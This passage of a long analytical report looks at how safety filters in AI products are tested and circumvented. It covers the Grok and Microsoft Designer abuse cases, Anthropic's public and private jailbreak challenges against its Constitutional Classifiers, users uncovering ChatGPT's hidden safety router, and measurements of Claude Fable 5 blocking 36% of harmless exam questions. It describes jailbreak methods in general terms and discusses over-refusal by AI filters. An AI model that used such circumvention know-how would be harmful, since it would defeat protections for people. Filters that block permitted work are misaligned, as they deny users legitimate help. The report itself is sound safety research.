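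Most governments directed their response at the company. By mid-January, California's attorney general was investigating xAI and some countries had blocked Grok, according to LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). France, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were among the other countries looking into Grok. The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January. It was still open in early February, as was one by Ofcom, the British media regulator, which called the matter its highest priority.

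X put more of the responsibility on its users. A spokesperson told TechSpot (2026) that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That rule is reasonable for people who deliberately humiliate others, but it is a weak defence for a company whose product would carry out a request even after the user described the harm.

### Conduct that separates harm from testing

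The Reuters reporters typed requests much like those of the people they were investigating. The differences lay in what they did around the requests.

| | 4chan game | Storm-2139, as alleged | Reuters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the images | Famous women who had not agreed | Celebrities who had not agreed | The reporters themselves |
| Sharing of methods | Tips and wording for other players | Tools and detailed instructions for customers | Results, with a few example requests |
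| Contact with the company | None reported | Hidden behind stolen keys | Asked for comment and published the findings |
| Money | None reported | Sold access | Ordinary journalism |

Harm to real people is the clearest sign that a group is doing more than testing a filter. A tester can check whether a filter blocks sexual images of real people by using their own photograph, or that of a colleague who has agreed. Reuters also learned what it needed to know without asking for nudity or explicit sex acts, which might have broken American law. A tester learns nothing more about the filter by using a stranger's photograph, and has already done some of the harm if the attempt produces a sexual image.

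Shared recipes let people cause that harm who could not have done so alone. Storm-2139's program allegedly let people with little technical skill use stolen keys, and according to an unconfirmed claim in an email to Microsoft's lawyers, a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Telegram users also exchanged tips for making images with Grok. Sharing results is not suspicious in itself, since the YouTube testers published thousands of them and their list helped people avoid losing money. But a working recipe for sexual images mainly helps people make more of them.

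Secrecy is a less reliable sign of bad intent. As far as anyone knows, the 4chan players didn't report their findings to Microsoft or OpenAI, but they posted them on a public board where Graphika could read them. Some people who investigate openly also get little cooperation. Oliver Marsh, head of technology research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research into the problem. A company that blocks such researchers can't treat a group's failure to report its findings as proof of bad intent.

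Making money from abuse makes it easier to repeat and gives a company like Microsoft more to sue over, but a group that makes no money isn't necessarily harmless. The 4chan players apparently made their pictures for compliments, and those pictures reached tens of millions of people.

These groups were arguably useful, since they found that Designer's filters did not work and Microsoft improved them within days of the publicity. However, the same knowledge was available without harming anyone. Neowin reports that a Microsoft employee also produced evidence that Designer's safeguards were failing, and that the company blocked more requests a few days after he raised concerns again. The 4chan group mostly added pressure on Microsoft, and it harmed Swift and the other women in doing so.

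The analyst López G. wanted AI companies to monitor these communities and report how their members got around safeguards, according to The Western Journal. Companies could then learn from the groups without rewarding them. Without having to decide whether the 4chan users were a red team, Microsoft could have read their thread before the Swift images reached X, fixed the weaknesses they were discussing, and banned any accounts it could link to them.

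## Anthropic's public challenge to break its classifiers (2025)

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of safety classifiers it was developing to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two days later it added cash prizes. It had already tested the classifiers in a longer private round with selected participants. In both rounds, the goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that works across a class of forbidden requests.

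### How the classifiers learn

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. Anthropic's announcement of the public round gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method, includes the rules for chemical weapons. The forbidden topics include acquiring, producing and dispersing the most dangerous chemicals. The list of permitted topics is much longer and runs from school chemistry to fireworks. It also includes counterfeiting money and planning an assassination, presumably because this classifier only has to recognise chemical weapons and other safeguards deal with the rest.

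Anthropic then uses a version of Claude without the usual refusal training to write example questions and answers, both allowed and forbidden. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add harmless questions from contractors. Finally, they train the input and output classifiers, both language models, on the labelled examples. If the company changes its mind about a topic, it can rewrite the rule and generate new examples without collecting real requests.

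The output classifier has the harder task, because it must judge an answer before Claude has finished it. It is trained on the beginnings of answers, each labelled by whether the whole answer was harmful, so it learns to predict whether an unfinished answer will turn out to be harmful. It updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. But when Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to attacks, they found 117 that would have given away harmful information before the classifier stopped them.

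### The private round

Anthropic ran the private round through HackerOne and received about 800 applications. Applicants stated on the form whether they were newcomers, part-time testers or hobbyists, or full-time bug hunters. Claude 3 Opus graded their answers to open-ended questions for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

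Over two months, contestants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. For each question, Anthropic drew up a checklist of facts from the answers of a model without safeguards. A contestant's answer passed if its score on the checklist was at least half the average score of those answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many answers passed, and paid $95,000 in total.

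No report passed on all ten questions, so Anthropic concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Nine reports passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant passed on six across several reports. The often-quoted "3,000 hours" of testing is a cautious figure. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400, based partly on participants' own accounts of their time.

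The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, but the prototype was a reasonable first test of whether any filter could withstand the attacks. Refusals didn't affect the contest's score, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

Many contestants attacked the scoring instead of the filter. Some of the highest-scoring answers were very long or answered a more innocent question, which earned points on the checklist without giving a would-be poisoner much help. One report seemed to succeed on every question, but only because a software bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the classifier, which is fair, but a real attacker would still have received the text. Testing the classifier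 on its own would probably not have revealed the bug.

### The automated test

Anthropic's best-known figures come from a different system than the one tested in the private round. After that round, the developers expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and built new classifiers, covering only chemical weapons, from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic then tested them with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

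The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise for questions about chemistry.

Nobody had yet shown that one system could resist determined human attackers and still be pleasant to use. The testers had attacked a prototype that refused almost half of all traffic, while the version with few refusals had faced only automated attacks.

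### Eight levels in seven days

The public round ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, which contestants had to pass in order. On the first day, a bug in the interface let some contestants, including the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, advance without a jailbreak, according to VentureBeat. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

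| | Private round | Public round |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Highest prize on offer | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Anthropic's chart of the results shows that 339 people passed the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out everyone who failed it.

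Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four contestants or teams did so in the last two. Valen Tagliabue was the first. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova found the only method that Anthropic accepted as universal. Anthropic called Hunter Senft-Grupp's method borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and relied on part of the answer to the last one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that the other two winners, Tagliabue and Andres Aldana, used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid $25,000 more than it had promised so that all four would get something.

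The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Contestants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix the weakness. The grader, also Claude, refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most people submitted again, and Anthropic estimates that grading faults changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

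The contest lasted a week, but a real attacker might have months. The winners all succeeded near the end, so a longer contest would quite possibly have produced more of them.

### Whether a partial jailbreak should count

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read AI blog, objected to the goal of the contest on the day the contest opened. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions "would still be a result that demonstrated concerning gaps" in the protection. A method that got detailed answers to seven of the eight questions would not have been universal by the contest's definition.

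Sharma and colleagues base Anthropic's definition on an attacker who wants to make a weapon but has no expertise. This attacker can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and needs specific instructions at nearly every stage, so a jailbreak that works only now and then wouldn't be enough.

They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose that making a weapon takes a number of steps, all of which must succeed. With full instructions the attacker has a 95% chance at each step, and with half the detail a 50% chance. They assume, from the results of their best contestant, that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full instructions 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The average chance of completing one step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%. Raising each figure to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing them all:

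| Steps needing help | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 5 | 77% | 27% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% |

Over 50 steps, the classifiers cut the attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues simulated the process and got a median reduction factor of about 100,000. They call the model illustrative because real steps differ in difficulty and a person can ask again after a mistake.

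The first two rows support Willison's view. An attacker with a chemistry degree who is stuck on one step needs only one good answer, and the classifiers would hardly reduce that person's chances of getting it. In the private round, only four reports got a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. Blocking the other nine questions would not stop a skilled attacker who needs only the answer to the easiest.

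Still, some partial successes give an attacker little capability gain, meaning the benefit of a jailbreak beyond what other tools already provide. Willison asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek the contest's first question, about protective measures for handling a nerve agent, and got a confident answer, so passing that level added little. Neither a count of questions answered nor a yes-or-no test for universality is enough to determine how dangerous a partial jailbreak is.

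Anthropic paid for partial results in the private round and published how many questions each report had answered. In its later testing it counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that passed on at least six of eight questions. But it also changed its prizes to pay more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. It drew the same distinction in June 2026, when it classed the jailbreak behind the withdrawal of Fable 5 as potentially "narrow, non-universal" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks.

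### The bounties and the second generation

Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty in May, this time for unreleased classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It raised the top reward to $25,000 and started with people from the earlier private programme. On 22 May it moved the participants to a new bounty for Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

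In January 2026 Anthropic published the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. Its final version combines an activation probe with a second, larger classifier, the same arrangement Anthropic ran in the background on Sonnet 4.5's traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs that human testers had attacked. The computing column shows how much computation each set of safeguards uses, as a percentage of what the old pair used.

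| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Computing | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, activation probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computing. The second design was safer than the first but used 50% more computing, because a larger model checked every answer. Screening in two stages removed most of that computing. Anthropic puts the final overhead at about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

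The evidence on safety is weaker than the table suggests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and none found a jailbreak that passed on all eight questions. But they found only one weakness in 198,000 attempts, which is too few for a reliable comparison. If the final design had been as weak as the first, testers would have found about four weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the prizes, which further complicates the comparison. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design.

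Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that comparison is the 0.38-point rise in the 2025 paper, which came from a small sample and a different set of rules. Compared with the old design in the table, the drop is about a third, and two of the other designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. The 0.05% covers all flagged traffic, some of which may have been harmful, so it isn't strictly a false-positive rate.

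### What the testers contributed

Cunningham and colleagues credit the move to a single classifier for both question and answer more directly to red-teaming than they do any other change. Further attacks on the first generation had revealed two kinds of weakness, both of which arose because one classifier received only the question and the other only the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much such attacks reduce a model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered a set of difficult science questions with 74% accuracy, which fell to 49% with one attack and 32% with another. A jailbroken model may therefore be worse at chemistry, but the gap between the two results worried the developers because somebody might find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

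The testers' logs were also useful. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated the activation probes on about 7,000 human red-teaming exchanges, all from testers whose work had never been used to train a classifier, which implies that other testers' work had been.

The February contest may have led to the new design, but this has not been established. Anthropic had promised to use what it learned, and one of the two kinds of weakness, disguised answers, was among the contest's successful approaches. But Cunningham and colleagues attribute the discovery of the weaknesses to "additional adversarial testing" without naming the contest. Many of the attempts in that testing probably came from the May 2025 bounties, because the first two designs in their comparison protected the same models as the bounties, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

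The low-compute first stage came from Anthropic's earlier research, not from the contestants. In 2025, Anthropic published work on reducing the compute needed for monitoring, which found that a simple activation probe could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. The researchers wanted further tests against attackers who adapt to the defence, and red-teaming later provided them.

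### What a contest measures and what it misses

A contest gives the lab records that independent probing rarely provides. The people who collected ChatGPT's blocked names published what they found, but nobody knows how many names they tried, whereas Anthropic could count every failed attempt. In the private round, contestants also had to submit their message IDs so that Anthropic's staff could retrieve and regrade the exact exchanges. Because everyone worked on the same questions with the same checklist, Anthropic could compare one attack with another and, with some caution, one year's classifiers with the next.

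Permission makes probing safer for both hobbyists and labs. Contestants had been invited to seek forbidden answers and had a place to report any they got. For the private round, Anthropic chose questions that didn't themselves reveal anything dangerous. Some people had joined for other reasons, so Cunningham and colleagues counted requests only from users whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time, in case the others were using the free access for their own work. Anthropic also later replaced free credits with access to a single test model.

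The challenge offered no prize for showing that the prototype refused a harmless question, such as one about cleaning products. The average refusal rate on real traffic provides only part of this missing information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless science questions more often than a separate classifier did, a kind of fault that a biology student would notice long before a contestant would.

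Contests also run for a limited time, and their prizes determine what people look for. To be paid in the private round, contestants needed answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to go further. No contestant found a jailbreak that passed on all eight questions against the third design in the table, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. If no contestant succeeds, that is good evidence about what several hundred people will do for a few tens of thousands of dollars, but weaker evidence about what a patient team with its own software could do.

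Some people would never apply to test Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic selected its private testers partly for their ethics, and later contests required participants to accept terms on how it stored and used their data. A group like the one Microsoft sued, which allegedly sold access to stolen accounts, would gain nothing from signing such terms. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, and it runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for attempts the live ones missed. Since May 2025 it has also accepted reports from people who come across universal jailbreaks for biological weapons posted on social media and other public sites.

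## Users uncover ChatGPT's switch to a safety model (2025)

In late September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that a model they had not chosen was answering some of their messages. OpenAI had started testing a safety router, which checks each message and sends sensitive ones to a more cautious model. It worked like the fallback Anthropic later built for Fable 5, except that ChatGPT displayed no notice when it switched. Users came across the router in ordinary use, without being invited to test anything, and then looked for evidence of it.

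### From announcement to discovery

ChatGPT already had a router for another purpose. Since OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, the router had chosen between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a question before answering. Paying subscribers could still select a model themselves, and some preferred GPT-4o, an older model they found warmer.

In its post *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said it would soon send "some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It gave one example of a trigger, signs of acute distress.

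A post on a personal blog, *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* (2025), quotes an unnamed source who says users first noticed the switch on 25 or 26 September. On 27 September a user on X published data showing that a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented, was answering some messages.

The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said that ChatGPT might change models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each switch applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

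### Lex's 48 exchanges

Lex (2025) published a detailed study of the router, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, on the same day as Turley's statement. The study examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, and Lex published the raw data.

The paper's best evidence is the technical data that came with ChatGPT's replies. One field recorded that automatic switching was on, another that the switcher had chosen the model, and a third named the model that answered. In the switched exchanges, that model was "gpt-5-chat-safety", although the user had selected GPT-5 in its automatic mode. These fields are much better evidence than a change in tone, and Turley's statement confirmed the switching.

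Lex then tried to work out what triggered the switch. Lex had given ChatGPT a persona called Nexus and often addressed it by name. Messages with no sign of distress caused a switch, including "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus" and a question about how Nexus's view differed from the language model's.

The paper's main comparison is between two requests for a summary. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the selected model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex concluded that the router reacted to any emotional or personal wording, and that its real function was to police users' relationships with the chatbot.

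The few clear examples are enough to show that the router switched some messages without obvious distress in them, but the claim about "any" such wording needs more evidence. Lex picked out the exchanges that had triggered the router and sorted them by intent. To support the claim, Lex also needed to look for warm messages that the router didn't switch. The paper doesn't report how many such messages there were, or how many of the 48 exchanges the router switched. All the exchanges came from one user, and the Nexus persona may have made every message look more personal than the same words would from somebody else.

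Lex used DeepSeek V3.1, a language model from China, for the sorting and doesn't report checking its labels by hand. The paper explains each switch in confident detail, even treating "Mmm.." as a powerful signal of emotion. But neither Lex nor DeepSeek had access to the classifier, so these explanations are guesses, like Claude's account of the error that stopped Loukides's news summaries.

The claim about OpenAI's purpose goes furthest beyond the data. A router built to find people in crisis could also flag affectionate users by mistake, and outsiders would see the same switching. Lex also accuses OpenAI of breaking chief executive Sam Altman's promise to "treat our adult users like adults" and allow flirtatious talk on request. But the paper records only which model answered. It doesn't compare the answers, so it can't show that the safety model refused to flirt or was worse at anything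 else.

Lex also slightly overstates the secrecy. OpenAI had announced the plan and given acute distress as one example of a trigger. But it had not told users that the switching had begun, which model would answer, or how easily a message could trigger it. This mattered most to people who had selected GPT-4o. People using the automatic mode, as in Lex's test, had at least agreed to let ChatGPT choose between models.

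### How to build a matched pair

A matched pair is two requests that are identical except for one feature. If a router repeatedly sends them to different models, that feature is the likely cause. Outsiders can use this method because it requires no access to the classifier, its scores or its threshold.

Lex's two requests are only roughly matched. One contains both praise and a name, so either could explain the different results. The requests also seem to refer to different replies at different points in the conversation, and a router may take earlier messages into account. Lex reports only one result for each request.

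Chance could also explain Lex's result, because OpenAI was still testing the router and may have switched only some of the messages that qualified. If it switched half the messages in a conversation, regardless of their wording, a pair would have only its warm request switched, as Lex's did, one time in four. Ten pairs in a row would show that pattern about once in a million.

A stronger test would use perhaps 40 requests, each in four versions: plain, with praise, with the name, and with both. The tester would send every version in a new conversation, in random order, from many accounts and on several days. Random order guards against a change to the router partway through the test. Using many accounts helps in case OpenAI is testing the router on only some customers or applying stricter settings to some of them. The tester should also decide beforehand what to count and publish every result.

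The tester looks only at pairs that split, meaning the two versions of a request went to different models, because the other pairs give no evidence that the wording matters. If wording makes no difference, each split is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose 12 of 40 pairs split, and in 11 of those the router switched only the warm version. A fair coin would land heads at least 11 times in 12 tosses about 0.3% of the time, so luck would be a poor explanation. The warm versions would have been switched 10 more times than their counterparts across the 40 pairs, a difference of 25 percentage points.

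The YouTube testers came closer to this design in 2019, when they replaced the suspect words in 33 rejected titles. But even with a perfect set of pairs, testers can only identify what triggers a router, not why the company wanted it to trigger.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI said that people were turning to ChatGPT at very difficult moments, and that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. GPT-4o was a particular worry because an update had made it too agreeable, and OpenAI had withdrawn that update in the spring of 2025. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the updated model had even affirmed users' destructive emotions.

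In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI described its work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. The clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the models' actual ones and advised on the general approach. OpenAI estimated that responses that did not fully meet its own standards had fallen by 65% to 80%.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
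|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor responses, October GPT-5 against August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor responses, October GPT-5 against GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The 65% to 80% figure is weak evidence for the router because it mainly compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI had retrained on 3 October. The last row is more relevant because it compares GPT-4o with the kind of model that answered sensitive messages in its place. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and clearly preferred the newer model, although they disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time.

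OpenAI's automated tests showed larger gains. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the mental health score rises from 27% to 93% and the emotional reliance score from 51% to 98%. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score worse on them than it would have in ordinary use.

None of these figures measures how often the router switched a harmless message. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a system for detecting such rare conversations has to tolerate some false positives. It estimates that only about 300 in a million messages show signs of unusual attachment to ChatGPT, so a classifier that wrongly flagged even 1% of the rest would switch almost 10,000 by mistake. The 1% is hypothetical, but at any similar error rate, most of the switched messages would be ones like Lex's.

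The third column of the table also makes Lex's guess about the router's purpose more plausible than it looked in September. OpenAI was worried about people becoming attached to ChatGPT, and a classifier trained to detect this might well flag a user who warmly thanks a persona by name. But OpenAI distinguishes ordinary friendly use from attachment that damages a person's relationships or obligations. By that standard, Lex's examples look like false positives or part of a deliberate safety margin.

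A wide safety margin is easier to defend here than in a filter that refuses requests, because the user still gets an answer. OpenAI's case is therefore reasonable for someone in danger. It's weaker for someone who chose GPT-4o for its manner, because the switch took that away.

### The users' objections

*OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the new protections, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers who objected to losing their chosen model when they raised emotional or legally sensitive topics. By then, users had found that ChatGPT also appeared to route requests that might involve something illegal to a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini".

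Some of the evidence users offered was much weaker than Lex's. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user called Diana scored GPT-4o's fiction on seven qualities, such as subtext and rhythm. The total fell from 14 out of 14 to 4 within days. Diana chose the qualities, awarded the points and compared passages from different scenes, so the scores mostly reflect Diana's disappointment. The drop could have come from a switch to another model, a change in GPT-4o itself, or a worse passage than usual.

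Others in the thread argued that OpenAI was really switching models to save money, and pointed to GPT-5's lower input price. A participant replied that a company's prices don't reveal its costs. The theory also fits poorly with the original plan to send messages to reasoning models, which generally use more computing power. Matched pairs could help test it too, since a router meant only to save money would have little reason to treat a polite request differently from a warm one.

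Users were still angry in November, when OpenAI held a question session on Reddit about its new GPT-5.1 models. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes within hours, and most of the replies were sharply critical. Users said ChatGPT had switched models after they complained about work, wrote romantic scenes or described violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some neurodivergent users, who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, found the changes in its behaviour especially disruptive. Many asked why ChatGPT let them select a model if OpenAI could overrule them, and paying customers wanted a way to turn the router off.

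OpenAI staff answered only a small fraction of the questions, though the company said it had "a lot of feedback to work on". The session was a poor sample of ChatGPT's users, most of whom never choose a model. It also attracted people who had noticed a switch and disliked it, so it can't show how common the switches were. But it gave OpenAI a list of situations to check, including fictional violence and office complaints, which went well beyond what Lex had tested.

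### What happened to the router

OpenAI changed the router within a week of the discovery. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the default model, GPT-5 Instant, handled distress as well as the reasoning model did after OpenAI retrained it on 3 October. OpenAI would therefore send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. This doesn't quite match what users saw in November, when some replies were labelled "retried with 5.1 thinking mini".

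On 11 December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe this as a way to "maximize choice" and don't mention distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the change also ended the safety routing for these users, which OpenAI justified by citing the better safety scores of GPT-5.2 Instant, its newest default model. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since reasoning models cost more to run and their slow answers had reportedly reduced ChatGPT's daily users.

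Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* raised the concern that the saving would harm people in distress. Whether it did depends on how good the new default model was. But if the October arrangement was still in force, these users lost little, because their sensitive messages were already going to an Instant model.

Paying subscribers kept the router, but its later history is less clear. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's ordinary plans. This ended the dispute over switching users away from that model, but didn't give them what they wanted. In March OpenAI let paying users turn off automatic switching from Instant to Thinking, its reasoning model. This resembles the off switch they had asked for, but OpenAI describes it as a reasoning setting and doesn't say whether it affects safety routing.

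By May, OpenAI was emphasising a different method. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation. A separate model writes short "safety summaries", temporary notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use when there is a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. The announcement doesn't mention routing, and it's unclear whether a separate safety route still exists. Outsiders would probably find the newer method harder to detect, because the model's name stays the same whether or not it has been given a summary.

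### What a model's name can reveal

Users found the router within about two days of its apparent start because ChatGPT's data included the name of the answering model. Asking ChatGPT which model was answering, as Turley suggested, was less reliable. By October OpenAI was adding a "Used GPT-5" label to switched replies. Its help page, which a participant in Diana's thread quoted, warned that a model could be wrong about its own identity and called the label the "source of truth". One user still complained that the mobile app did not show the switch and that the desktop version hid it behind a tiny icon.

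Labels and data fields can also disagree. In the spring of 2026, LyraHalewick's *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days* reported that exported data listed GPT-5.5 as the selected model but GPT-5.4 as the one used for every reply. Another user with the same problem saw GPT-5.4 in a web browser but GPT-5.5 in the phone app for the same message, and suspected a display fault. OpenAI's support staff passed the case to specialists, and after more than two weeks both users found the problem gone, though nobody in the thread explained it. Lex's data fields were not ambiguous in this way, because Turley had confirmed the switching.

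The September discovery also showed that the trigger users observed differed from the one OpenAI had announced. Secrecy made this mismatch harder to excuse, as Anthropic found in 2026 when it hid a limit on AI research requests. Despite the weaknesses in Lex's paper, the mismatch was useful to OpenAI, which could check its own records to see whether the classifier was misfiring on affectionate messages or whether the company had meant to switch them and had described the rule badly. It would need to retrain the classifier in the first case but only clarify its announcement in the second. In October, OpenAI's help page still gave acute distress as its only example, so a user who had lost GPT-4o after thanking it by name could not tell which had happened.

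## Users measure how often Claude Fable 5 blocks harmless questions (2026)

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that an older model would answer requests on certain topics, including some harmless requests. Fable 5's users therefore knew about the switching from the start, unlike ChatGPT users in 2025. They wanted to know how often it happened, and the rates they found ranged from almost never to every time, depending on the subject.

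### A model released behind wide filters

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic thought the model could give attackers real help, so it added classifiers to the public version in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user was supposed to see a notice.

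Fable 5's biology and chemistry filter was much broader than those of earlier Claude models, which had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had broadened the filter because well-funded groups might use the model for dangerous research and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

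Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the filters would block some benign requests at first. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts every fallback, including those triggered by harmful requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond when asked to quantify the refusals.

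Anthropic's users had made similar complaints two months earlier, after the release of Opus 4.7. In April 2026, people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, filed more than 30 reports of policy warnings on apparently harmless content, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. Examples included prompts in Russian, teaching material on cybersecurity and work on the structure of biological molecules. Such reports had become much more common since October 2025, but complaints can increase because a filter has become stricter or because more people use the product. Calculating how often the filter blocked harmless requests would also require a count of those that went through.

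### One hundred and twenty exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a study on a website called seconds0, did this with 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions for testing language models. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sorted the subjects into three bands:

- School mathematics, philosophy and econometrics have no plausible connection with weapons, so any block would be a plain mistake.
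- School biology, college chemistry and college medicine are ordinary courses close to the topics that worried Anthropic.
- Virology and computer security are subjects that the tester expected the classifiers to target.

The tester sent each question to Fable 5 in a separate run of Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script recorded whether each run returned an answer or a policy error, so nobody had to decide whether a vague reply counted as a refusal. The tester then put the same questions to Opus 4.8 as a control.

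Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, and Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The table's last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true block rates that would fit the result.

| Subject | Questions blocked | Share | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 45% to 92% |
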